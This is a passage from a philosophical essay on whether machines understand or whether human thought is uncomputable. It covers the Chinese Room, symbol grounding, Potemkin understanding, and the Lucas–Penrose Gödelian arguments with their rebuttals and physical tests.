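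Searle expected critics to object that "understand" has many meanings and degrees, and he agreed that it does. He understood English fully, French less well, German less still and Chinese not at all, and he thought the clear cases were enough for his argument. But English and Chinese differ for him in all four senses. He can reason with English sentences, he can model what they describe, he knows which things the words refer to, and they feel meaningful to him. The comparison therefore doesn't show which of these the program lacks.

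#### The systems reply

What Searle calls the systems reply is an objection to Premise 1. It holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. On this view, it is no more surprising that the man doesn't understand Chinese than that a single neuron doesn't.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Some defenders reply that he would then contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle objects that the English subsystem knows the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle to write after which.

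This answer assumes that a person has access to everything that a process in their head keeps track of. A clerk who carried out a chess program's instructions by hand could beat a strong player without knowing that the instructions had anything to do with chess. The calculation must still keep track of where the king is, or the moves would be poor. Likewise, the man's ignorance does not show that the process he carries out lacks a model of restaurants.

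Searle's argument is stronger when "understand" means the felt grasp of a meaning. It is hard to believe that memorising a rulebook would create a second stream of experience in the man's head, one he knows nothing about. But that is an intuition about an unfamiliar case, and a program that could pass for a native speaker might be so large that nobody's intuitions about it are very reliable.

Searle also objects that the systems reply implies his stomach understands, because at some level of description a stomach processes information too. A defender can say that stomachs don't answer questions about stories. Searle responds that the Chinese symbols carry information only for the people outside who interpret them, and that those people could interpret his digestion the same way.

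#### The robot reply

Another group of critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. The computer's symbols would then be causally connected to objects such as kettles and hamburgers.

Searle first points out that anyone who makes this reply accepts that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this. He is still only matching shapes, so he concludes that the robot understands nothing.

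Again, what the operator knows may not determine what the robot as a whole can do. The robot's word for a kettle would be tied to kettles in the ordinary sense that seeing one makes the robot produce the word, and hearing the word lets it fetch one. If "having words tied to things" means only that, the robot's words are tied to things. Searle requires something more, which he thinks brains produce through their particular causal powers.

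#### Perfect answers

Searle assumes from the beginning that the Chinese Room gives perfect answers, so the argument can't be evidence that machines will hit a limit in what they can do, though people often quote it that way. He needs this assumption because if the room made mistakes, a supporter of strong AI could say it was running the wrong program. He also grants that a robot's behaviour could match a human's over a wide range, and says it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe such a robot had a mind, until one learned that it was following a formal program.

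If a room like this is possible, it counts against the implied claim. Suppose the people outside ask for a new Chinese poem or a proof of an unsolved theorem. To stay indistinguishable from native speakers, including poets and mathematicians, the room must sometimes produce good poems and proofs. It would then be doing creative work without understanding in Searle's sense. So anyone who accepts his argument needs a separate reason to expect machines to fail at creative work.

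### Bender and Koller's octopus

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment that does predict failure. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it becomes expert at predicting which messages follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself.

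The octopus handles small talk well. When she describes a catapult for coconuts, it can get by with praise, because similar messages have received praise before. Then a bear attacks her, and she says she has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus does not know what bears and sticks are, so it cannot work out a useful answer. Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they define as the link between words and what speakers intend to communicate.

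Neither the man in Searle's Chinese room nor Bender and Koller's octopus has access to what the symbols stand for. Searle says this doesn't affect the answers, while Bender and Koller say it does when a new situation in the conversation demands more than a stock reply. Only Bender and Koller's version gives any support to the implied claim or could be proved wrong by a test.

They ran a small test by giving the bear message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which produced useless replies. Current chatbots give usable advice, so the example no longer separates models from people, but that does not refute the principle behind it. The octopus had overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model has processed a vast amount of text, including many pages about bears. Its good answer may only mean that the situation was not new to it. Many models now also train on images, so the thought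 experiment does not cover them.

A fairer test uses facts that people rarely write down because everyone can see them, and Keller and Eisenmann describe a set of these. In a standard test of whether children can attribute false beliefs, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 could pass this test. But when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still answered "chocolate". Bender and Koller's argument predicts this kind of failure.

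A later analysis by Pi and colleagues complicates that conclusion. They found that the models could represent beliefs well enough, but many of their errors came from a poor grasp of what transparency implies. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers added a sentence explaining that a person can see into a transparent bag. That sentence supplied a fact about the physical world that the models had been missing.

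Newer models seem to need less help. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that reasoning models cope better with tests about other people's beliefs. It also explains that the cause is hard to identify because researchers can't switch off the reasoning in some of these models to compare the same model with and without it.

### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the octopus's difficulty in general terms. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains symbols with other symbols, so the learner can never connect any of them to anything outside the dictionary. Harnad called the question of how symbols get their meaning the symbol grounding problem.

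Harnad's own answer was that a small stock of basic words must be grounded directly, through a learned ability to recognise the things they name. Other words can then build on these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes needs only to be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes to recognise the first one they see. This requirement does not rule out digital computers in general, since a computer can learn to recognise horses from a camera.

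One of several replies on behalf of systems that learn from text is that the dictionary comparison underestimates how much the pattern of words reveals. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, traces this idea to a 1954 hypothesis in linguistics that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. The vectors that language models use for such words therefore lie close together, like neighbouring places on a map. This map can capture how meanings relate to one another, but people dispute whether it also connects any of them with the world.

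A second reply is that people borrow much of their grounding too. In an example from Hilary Putnam, a man who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when he says "elm", because some people in his community can tell them apart. People who are blind from birth also learn a good deal about colours from conversation. A language model might refer to elms in the same way. A critic can answer that Putnam's man has seen plenty of trees, and that a person who had borrowed the grounding for every word would be in a much stranger position.

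Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that language models draw on text that people have already grounded, but argue that this circumvents the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a question to a set of statements about the world. In the human route, a person consults reliable sources and interprets them. In the model's route, the person writes a prompt, the model produces text and the person interprets it. People also have a direct link to the world through experience, which the model's route lacks.

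For a situation *h*, write P<sub>human</sub>(*h*) for the statements that an ideally placed person could draw from the sources, and P<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) for those that a reader would draw from the model's output. The output is sound when

P<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ P<sub>human</sub>(*h*),

which means that every statement in the model's set is also in the human one. Suppose someone asks what happens to boiling water on a high mountain. The sources support the statement that it boils at a lower temperature. If the model adds that eggs therefore cook faster there, that statement lies outside the human set, and Floridi and colleagues classify it as a hallucination.

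They regard hallucinations as intrinsic to this kind of system, which would make the missing link to the world a practical problem. But their definition uses human sources as the standard of success, so a true statement that nothing in those sources supports also counts as a hallucination. The framework is useful for judging how reliably a model passes on existing knowledge, but much less useful for deciding whether it could discover something.

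The last reply is to give the system contact with the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. A language model that uses tools is an agent in this sense, and one that also processes images can check its descriptions against them. This is a modern version of the robot reply, and it meets Harnad's requirement far better than Searle's.

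### Block's lookup-table machine

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described another system that gives good answers without any understanding, a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. All the intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the conversations. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it, as well as on the behaviour itself.

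Such a table would be enormous. Schüle points out that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, sequences of ten words. Most of those are nonsense, and the table could leave them out. But even if every message from the judge is ten words long, with only ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10¹⁰ possible first messages. The machine needs one reply to each, fixed in advance, so only the judge's choices make the table grow.

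| Messages from the judge | Replies the table must hold for that point in the conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ (ten billion) |
| 2 | 10²⁰ |
| 4 | 10⁴⁰ |
| 8 | 10⁸⁰ |

Such a table is logically possible, so good answers do not prove that a machine works anything out. In practice, though, no machine could answer well for long by looking up whole conversations. By the eighth message, the table would need about 10⁸⁰ replies, roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. A language model with a trillion weights, or adjustable numbers, has a hundred million times too few to give each two-message history its own weight. If it still replies sensibly to most of them, it must be using procedures that apply to many cases.

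Those procedures might still be shallow. To find out, researchers need to compare the machine's answers to several questions, all of which anyone who grasps the idea would get right.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, carried out a comparison of this kind. They first explained that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and examiners choose questions that reveal those misunderstandings. For example, a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. A student who thinks the pattern is five, eight, five will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

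An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on all of them agrees with it everywhere. A system has potemkin understanding if it answers a keystone correctly but its interpretation is not *f*\*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, passing a human exam doesn't show that they have grasped it.

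The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological biases, then gave them three kinds of task on the same concepts. The models had to decide whether something was an example of a concept (classification), produce an example under certain constraints (generation), and change or complete an example (editing). Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum for the examples of bias.

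The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The figures below cover only concepts that a model had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported rate, all models | Lowest and highest model | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 | about 28% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 | 40% |

The last column differs for classification because guessing would be right half the time. The researchers doubled the error rate so that a model that guessed would have a rate of 1. The proceedings version of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* prints 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.

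GPT-4o correctly explained that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. But when the researchers gave it sides of 7 and 2 and asked for a possible third side, it answered 4, although 4 and 2 add up to only 6. In another case, it explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out", and then correctly said that the two words do not rhyme.

That last example led to a second test. The researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether the result was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning its two responses conflicted about a third of the time. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03.

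In a third test, models wrote and answered their own follow-up questions to a standard benchmark, then graded the answers. The average score was 0.62 on the same kind of scale, and the reasoning models did no better than the others. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.50, worse than DeepSeek-V3's 0.38, though DeepSeek-V3 does not write out its reasoning. Perhaps reasoning models write harder questions or grade more strictly, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

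*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that stating a definition is poor evidence of understanding even in people, since students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It also objects that the study had no human control group, so nobody knows how often people would fail the same tasks. The post adds that doubling the error rates makes the results look worse than they are, but it wrongly halves all three columns, when the researchers doubled only the classification figures. It still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and says people probably wouldn't do as poorly.

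Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the point about definitions. They tried larger keystones, which required correct classifications as well as a correct definition, and measured how often a model then answered all ten further questions correctly. The score rose from 0.19 with no classifications to 0.40 with four. That is still low, but the standard is demanding, since a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

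The formal definition is also flawed because it treats every wrong answer as a sign of misinterpretation, so someone who understands haiku perfectly but miscounts a syllable would have potemkin understanding. The results are good evidence that these models lacked understanding in the first sense for many of the concepts, since they could explain an idea without applying it reliably. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the error rates may not hold for systems in late 2026. The study also gives no reason to think the fault is permanent, and the large differences between models suggest that it depends on how developers build and train them.

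### How researchers, philosophers and the public use the word

People who study language models professionally disagree about whether to use the word "understand" at all. In mid-2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who responded, 51% agreed. Agreement rose to 67% when the question was about a model that also learned from other kinds of data, such as images. So about one respondent in six seems to have thought that a model must learn from more than text to understand language. The survey predates the release of ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed since.

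In their 2020 PhilPapers survey, which about 1,800 people answered in whole or in part, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers whether the Chinese Room "understands" or "doesn't understand". About 67% chose or leaned towards "doesn't understand", and 18% towards "understands". The room gives perfect answers by definition, so most of these philosophers must use "understand" to mean something beyond giving correct answers. The result doesn't show what they expect machines to achieve.

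The closest evidence on public opinion concerns experience. In 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States to rate ChatGPT's capacity to have experiences, and 67% rated it above the lowest option. More frequent users tended to give higher ratings.

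## Is human thought beyond what any computer can compute?

The most demanding form of the direct claim is that human thought includes something no computer can compute. The best-known argument for it starts from two theorems of mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The main argument against it comes from physics.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, specified exactly enough that a program could check any proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial, and sound if everything it proves is true. In this debate, formal systems and programs are interchangeable. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) explains that each formal system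 has a corresponding Turing machine that produces exactly its theorems.

Gödel turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He gave every symbol a number and combined these into one number for each formula. If "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2, the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and anyone can recover the formula by factorising 90. Proofs also have code numbers, so "this is a proof of that formula" becomes a claim in arithmetic.

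For any formal system F that includes enough arithmetic, Gödel could then construct a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), the proof would have a code number, and F could check the proof by calculating with that number. F would then also prove the denial of G(F), which would make it inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), which means that G(F) is true. This argument is the core of the first incompleteness theorem, that any consistent system of this kind leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved.

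The second theorem follows because the reasoning in the last paragraph can be formalized in F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F also proved that F is consistent, it would prove G(F), which a consistent F can't do. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove the formula that expresses its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument, premise by premise

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that the first theorem shows that the mind is not a Turing machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if he is right, no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of a person. Roger Penrose revived the argument in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*. In outline, it runs as follows:

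1. Suppose that some program F produces exactly the mathematical statements that a person can establish.
2. The person's mathematical reasoning is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove G(F).
4. The person can see that G(F) is true.
5. The person can therefore establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

F could be any program, so the conclusion is that no program matches the person. The person has to be an idealised mathematician with unlimited time, because real mathematicians produce only finitely many proofs, and a program can print any finite list.

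Step 3 is a theorem, but step 4 is doubtful. Gödel's proof shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G(F) is true, a person also has to see that F is consistent. For Peano arithmetic this is easy to believe. But a program that captured all of someone's mathematical ability might be as complicated as a brain, and Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, sees no reason to think that anyone could tell whether such a program was consistent just by examining it.

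People also have blind spots of the same kind. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can assert it without contradiction, but nobody would conclude from this that they have a power of insight that Lucas lacks.

Step 2 is just as doubtful, because even leading logicians have wrongly believed that their own axioms were sound. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that one of Frege's axioms led to a contradiction. Alonzo Church, who shares the credit for the Church–Turing thesis, published a system of logic in 1932 that two of his students later proved inconsistent.

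Turing had raised this point before Lucas wrote. In a 1947 lecture he said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. Gödel's theorem limits machines that never make mistakes, but not machines that sometimes guess wrong and correct themselves, as mathematicians do. In 1950 he added that nobody had proved the human intellect was free of such limits.

Penrose regards mathematicians' mistakes as correctable slips and thinks their underlying competence is sound. Chalmers is willing to grant this. He finds it implausible that human unsoundness is what stops a sound program from matching human arithmetic, so he looks for the deeper fault in Penrose's argument in the assumption that people can *know* they are sound.

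### Gödel's either-or

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he argued that at least one of two things must be true:

- no machine can produce exactly the mathematical truths that an idealised human mind can prove; or
- there are mathematical truths that even an idealised human mind could never prove.

If some program F matches the idealised mind, and both are sound, then G(F) is true but F can't prove it, so the mind can't prove it either.

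Gödel called this either-or a "mathematically established fact". He believed the first alternative and expected someone to prove it eventually, but he did not think he could. He thought it would imply that the mind is more than the brain, which looked to him like a finite machine made of neurons and their connections. He thought the second would imply that people discover mathematics rather than invent it.

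Koellner tested Gödel's either-or claim by writing down explicit principles for truth, for proof within a formal system and for proof by an idealised mind. The claim has a rigorous proof in the resulting framework, which he calls EAT. But results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the first alternative can't be proved in EAT. Koellner concludes that Lucas's argument and Penrose's early one fail, since EAT seems to include everything they assume.

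Carlson proved that an idealised reasoner can consistently know that it is a machine, as long as it doesn't know which machine it is. This helps show where the intuition goes wrong, because Lucas's argument requires the reasoner to be given F and to recognise F as both sound and its own.

### Penrose's two arguments of 1994

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose tried to close this gap. He first argued that if F captures human mathematical reasoning, people could inspect its axioms and rules and see that they were all sound, because no mathematician relies on rules that seem fundamentally dubious. Chalmers replies that F need not be written as axioms and rules. It could be a neural network or a simulation of a whole brain. A theorem of logic guarantees that an equivalent set of axioms and rules exists, but the rules might be as complicated as the original network, and nobody could tell by inspection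 whether they were valid.

Brain science might reveal which program a person runs, but Chalmers points out that this would bring in information from outside F. A system can, without contradiction, use outside evidence to learn that it is consistent.

Penrose's second argument, which Chalmers thinks most commentators overlooked, does not require anyone to inspect F. A mathematician reasons as follows:

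1. Suppose that I am F, and that I know it.
2. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound. I also know that F′ is sound, where F′ is F with the added statement "I am F".
3. So I know that G(F′) is true.
4. F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But with the knowledge that I am F, I am now equivalent to F′. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Strictly speaking, this shows only that I can't know I am F. Chalmers still considers it a serious challenge because it seems to rule out discovering by experiment which program human reasoning follows.

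His answer is that the contradiction comes from step 2, and would arise whether or not the mathematician were a machine. Take any reasoner, human or mechanical, who can do basic arithmetic, can draw simple inferences and can tell what they believe. Assume that they are also certain of their own consistency. By Gödel's method, there is a sentence G that is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe G. Then:

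1. If the reasoner believed G, they would also believe "I do not believe G", because that follows from G.
2. They can tell what they believe, so they would believe "I believe G" as well. Their beliefs would then be inconsistent.
3. The reasoner can work this out, and concludes: "If I am consistent, I do not believe G, and so G is true."
4. They are certain that they are consistent, so they come to believe G.
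5. By steps 1 and 2, they are now inconsistent.

This derivation doesn't assume that the reasoner is a computer. Certainty about one's own consistency is enough to produce the contradiction, so Penrose has no reason to blame it on the supposition that the mathematician is F. People may well be consistent, but they can't be certain of it in the way Penrose needs.

Logicians have since found a related problem in the notion of truth that Penrose's argument uses. Koellner (2018) explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* that Penrose needs a "type-free" notion of truth, one that can apply to sentences that themselves mention truth. Without restrictions, such notions lead to the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"). Shapiro argues in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument* that Penrose's premises are inconsistent if he uses an unrestricted notion, and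 that the usual restrictions either break his reasoning or require further assumptions. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. It constructs a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but finds the result implausible because it exploits an oddity of that theory.

### Two recent results

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) disputes the idea that machines can never prove their own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem seems to show. He accepts Gödel's mathematics but argues that the standard formula for consistency, which states that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, is too strong. The axioms of Peano arithmetic also fit structures that contain "infinite" numbers alongside the ordinary ones, and in some of these structures an infinite number satisfies the formula for being such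 a code. Real proofs are finite, so their codes are always ordinary numbers.

Artemov therefore offers a procedure instead of a single formula. Given any actual derivation in Peano arithmetic, the procedure finds the most complex formula in it, uses a definition of truth that covers formulas up to that complexity, and verifies that every line of the derivation is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it can't be one of the lines. Peano arithmetic can prove that the procedure always works. Artemov concludes that a machine can check its own consistency in the sense that matters, and that Lucas and Penrose were wrong to think it couldn't.

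This weakens the argument but leaves its central step in place. Artemov agrees that the machine still can't prove Gödel's formula, so Lucas can still claim that people see it to be true. Artemov also describes a trick procedure that passes the same formal test but would give the reassuring answer even for an actual proof of 0 = 1. Choosing the real procedure over the trick takes an informal judgement about what the proof means, which Penrose might count as insight. Artemov replies that the traditional view needs such a judgement too, since someone has to decide that Gödel's formula expresses consistency.

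Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use Gödel's technique to prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. They define a system as accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

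The simplest case adapts the proof about the halting problem. Someone writes a program that stops unless system A answers that it will stop. An accurate A can't give that answer, because giving it would make it false. So the program stops, and anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this proof, even though A can't give the answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan state that they are not defending Lucas and Penrose. In their example, the person solves the problem by assuming that A is accurate. A second computer that made the same assumption could solve it too, so the advantage over A is not unique to humans. The theorem also concerns specially constructed problems, and A might still solve a vast number of others.

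### Non-algorithmic understanding as part of physics

If minds are physical and human insight is uncomputable, the physical world must contain something uncomputable that produces it. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that it does. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system. By Gödel's theorem, it would leave some truths unproved, and they assume that these include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They propose that a further, non-algorithmic layer of reality settles these facts. A simulation is an algorithm, so they conclude that no computer could simulate the universe.

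Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that this confuses what a theory can prove with what a process can do. His example is Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid where a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. No program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Yet any laptop can run the game, because working out the next step doesn't require knowing this.

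Redden's objection is strong, though he is an independent author and his comment is only a few pages long. To show that a computer can't simulate the universe, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process whose next step depends on solving an uncomputable problem. They cite several undecidable questions in physics, including whether a quantum material has an energy gap above its lowest state. The proof about energy gaps shows that no single method can answer that question for every possible material. It also concerns idealised materials of unlimited size, whereas a brain is finite.

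The paper also gives no independent support to Penrose, because it relies on his argument to show that non-algorithmic understanding can reach truths beyond formal proof. An earlier paper from the same research programme, *Implications of Tarski's Undefinability Theorem on the Theory of Everything* (2024), is more explicit about this. It claims that the human mind can assert the truth of a theory's Gödel sentence, and that "human thought is either non-algorithmic or inconsistent". Turing thought people should take seriously the second possibility, that human thought is inconsistent.

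### The simulation argument

The main argument against uncomputable thought does not depend on any theory of how thinking works:

1. Everything that people say and do when they think results from physical processes in their brains, bodies and surroundings.
2. The known laws of physics cover these processes.
3. A computer can simulate any finite system that follows those laws, to any accuracy required.
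4. Good thinking does not depend on infinitely fine physical detail.
5. Therefore, some program could do whatever people's thinking enables them to do.

Step 3 is the thesis of Deutsch and Wolfram described earlier, which many writers call the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. It is not a theorem. The wave equation of Pour-El and Richards is a known exception in mathematics, but it needs very special starting conditions. Step 4 makes such exceptions less worrying. Brain tissue is warm and full of random molecular motion, and people still think competently through fevers, coffee and the loss of some brain cells. A process that needed exact starting values would be unlikely to survive there.

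The simulation only has to respond as well as a particular person might have, not predict what that person will say next. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think the brain is too chaotic for a simulation to respond even that well.

If a simulated mathematician writes out a valid proof, the result is a real proof. This limits the familiar objection that a simulation is not the real thing, since a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. The objection may apply to feelings, but not to anything whose value lies in the information produced.

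The program might also be too slow to use or too difficult for anyone to write, so the argument counts only against the claim that thought is uncomputable.

### Which premise Penrose denies

Penrose accepts step 1. Chalmers lists the four positions on awareness that Penrose distinguishes:

| Position | Does physical brain activity produce awareness? | Could a computer simulate that activity? | Would the simulation be aware? |
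|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, by carrying out the right computation | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | Not because of the computation alone |
| C | Yes | No | The question does not arise |
| D | Science cannot explain awareness at all | Left open | Left open |

Searle's view is close to position B, and Penrose holds position C. Penrose thinks the *known* laws of physics are computable, apart from their random elements, so he rejects step 2. He thinks brains use an undiscovered law of physics that is uncomputable. If he is right, step 3 does not apply to brains.

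He places the new law in a gap in quantum mechanics. Before anyone measures it, a quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. A measurement gives only one result, and physicists disagree about how or whether the superposition "collapses". In Penrose's theory, gravity causes the collapse. An object in two places at once bends space and time in two ways at once, and he suggests that this is unstable. The superposition lasts for a time of about

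τ ≈ ħ / E<sub>G</sub>,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E<sub>G</sub> is a gravitational energy that grows with the mass involved and the distance between its two positions. An electron could stay in a superposition for an immensely long time, but a cat would collapse almost at once.

Hameroff, who developed the idea with Penrose from the 1990s, proposed where in the brain this could happen. Neurons, like other cells, contain microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 millionths of a millimetre wide, made of a protein called tubulin. In the Penrose–Hameroff theory, called orchestrated objective reduction, many tubulin molecules enter a shared superposition. Other activity in the cell "orchestrates" this superposition until it reaches Penrose's threshold and collapses. According to the theory, each collapse is a moment of consciousness, and its outcome is neither random nor computable.

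Chalmers doubts that this explains consciousness. If it is puzzling how computation could produce experience, it is just as puzzling how quantum events in microtubules could. He allows that the theory might help explain behaviour if behaviour turned out to be uncomputable. But he adds that a reader who rejects the Gödelian argument has little reason to expect behaviour to be uncomputable.

### Tests of the quantum proposal

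The theory works only if superpositions last long enough to affect thinking. Contact with surrounding molecules destroys them, which is why engineers cool many quantum computers to near absolute zero. Hameroff and Penrose often link conscious moments to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles a second, which would require a superposition to last about 25 milliseconds.

In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in microtubules would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that he had assumed a superposition of states much further apart than the theory requires, and they disputed his treatment of electric charge. With their corrections, his formula gave between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They argued that a surrounding gel and layers of ordered water might shield the microtubules and extend this time about a thousandfold.

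| Estimate | How long the superposition lasts | Compared with 25 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 250 billion times too short |
| Hagan and colleagues, after corrections | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds | 250 to 2,500 times too short |
| Hagan and colleagues, with shielding | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds | Roughly long enough |

None of these figures is a measurement. Only the most favourable one meets the theory's requirement, and it depends on a protective effect that Hagan and his co-authors proposed but did not observe.

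Physicists have also tested the idea that gravity causes collapse. Some versions predict that matter constantly gives off faint radiation. In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported that a detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy had found less of this radiation than the simplest version predicts. Penrose does not think his own version produces such radiation, so the result does not rule it out.

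The most direct biological evidence is a 2024 experiment by Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College. The researchers gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then the anaesthetic gas isoflurane. They timed how long each rat took to lose the reflex of turning over when placed on its back. Rats took an average of 69 seconds longer with epothilone B than without it. The group had predicted a delay based on Hameroff's view that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by acting on microtubules.

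The effect was large for an experiment of this kind and is some evidence that microtubules play a part in anaesthesia. But microtubules also give cells their structure and carry materials along neurons, so a drug that alters them could delay anaesthesia without any quantum effect. The experiment did not measure a superposition and had no bearing on whether anything in the rats' brains was uncomputable.

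### Why a quantum brain would gain only speed

Even if microtubules worked as a quantum computer, people could not compute anything that an ordinary computer can't. The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit, which can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. To describe three qubits, an ordinary computer needs a list of 2³ = 8 numbers, one for each combination from 000 to 111. Each step of the quantum computation changes these numbers by a known rule, so the ordinary computer can update the list. At the end, it calculates the probability of each result and picks one at random with those probabilities.

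The list doubles in length with every extra qubit. For 50 qubits it has about 10¹⁵ numbers, and for 300 it has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Simulating 300 qubits this way is hopeless in practice, but the definition of "computable" sets no limit on time or memory. A quantum brain would therefore support a claim about speed, but not the claim that human thought is beyond what any computer can compute.

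This is why Penrose needs more than quantum effects. The collapse itself must follow a rule that no program can reproduce. Finding superpositions that lasted a full second in living neurons would meet one condition of his theory, but would not be evidence that the collapse is uncomputable. Campero and colleagues make a similar distinction when they classify quantum objections to conscious machines. If an objection requires only that the brain perform quantum computation, it may not rule out conscious digital machines, depending on whether quantum computers count as digital.

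### What the claim predicts and what would refute it

If human thought is uncomputable, machines should never match the best human mathematicians, however much computing power they have. Nobody can prove that thought is uncomputable from test scores alone, because for any finite set of questions there is a program that prints the right answers. Even if people outperformed every machine for a century, the reason might be that nobody had written the right program.

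Finding evidence against this claim is easier than proving it. A detailed brain simulation that did mathematics as well as the original brain would refute it, although nobody is close to building one. If machines matched mathematicians on every kind of problem that anyone could check, no observable mathematical ability would require uncomputable insight. AI systems have already produced new mathematical results. Aaronson predicts that within years, AI of the current kind will match the best human performance in any contest with suitably objective rules, as long as it has enough examples and the contest wasn't designed specifically to tell people from machines. He notes that this prediction seems to contradict Penrose.

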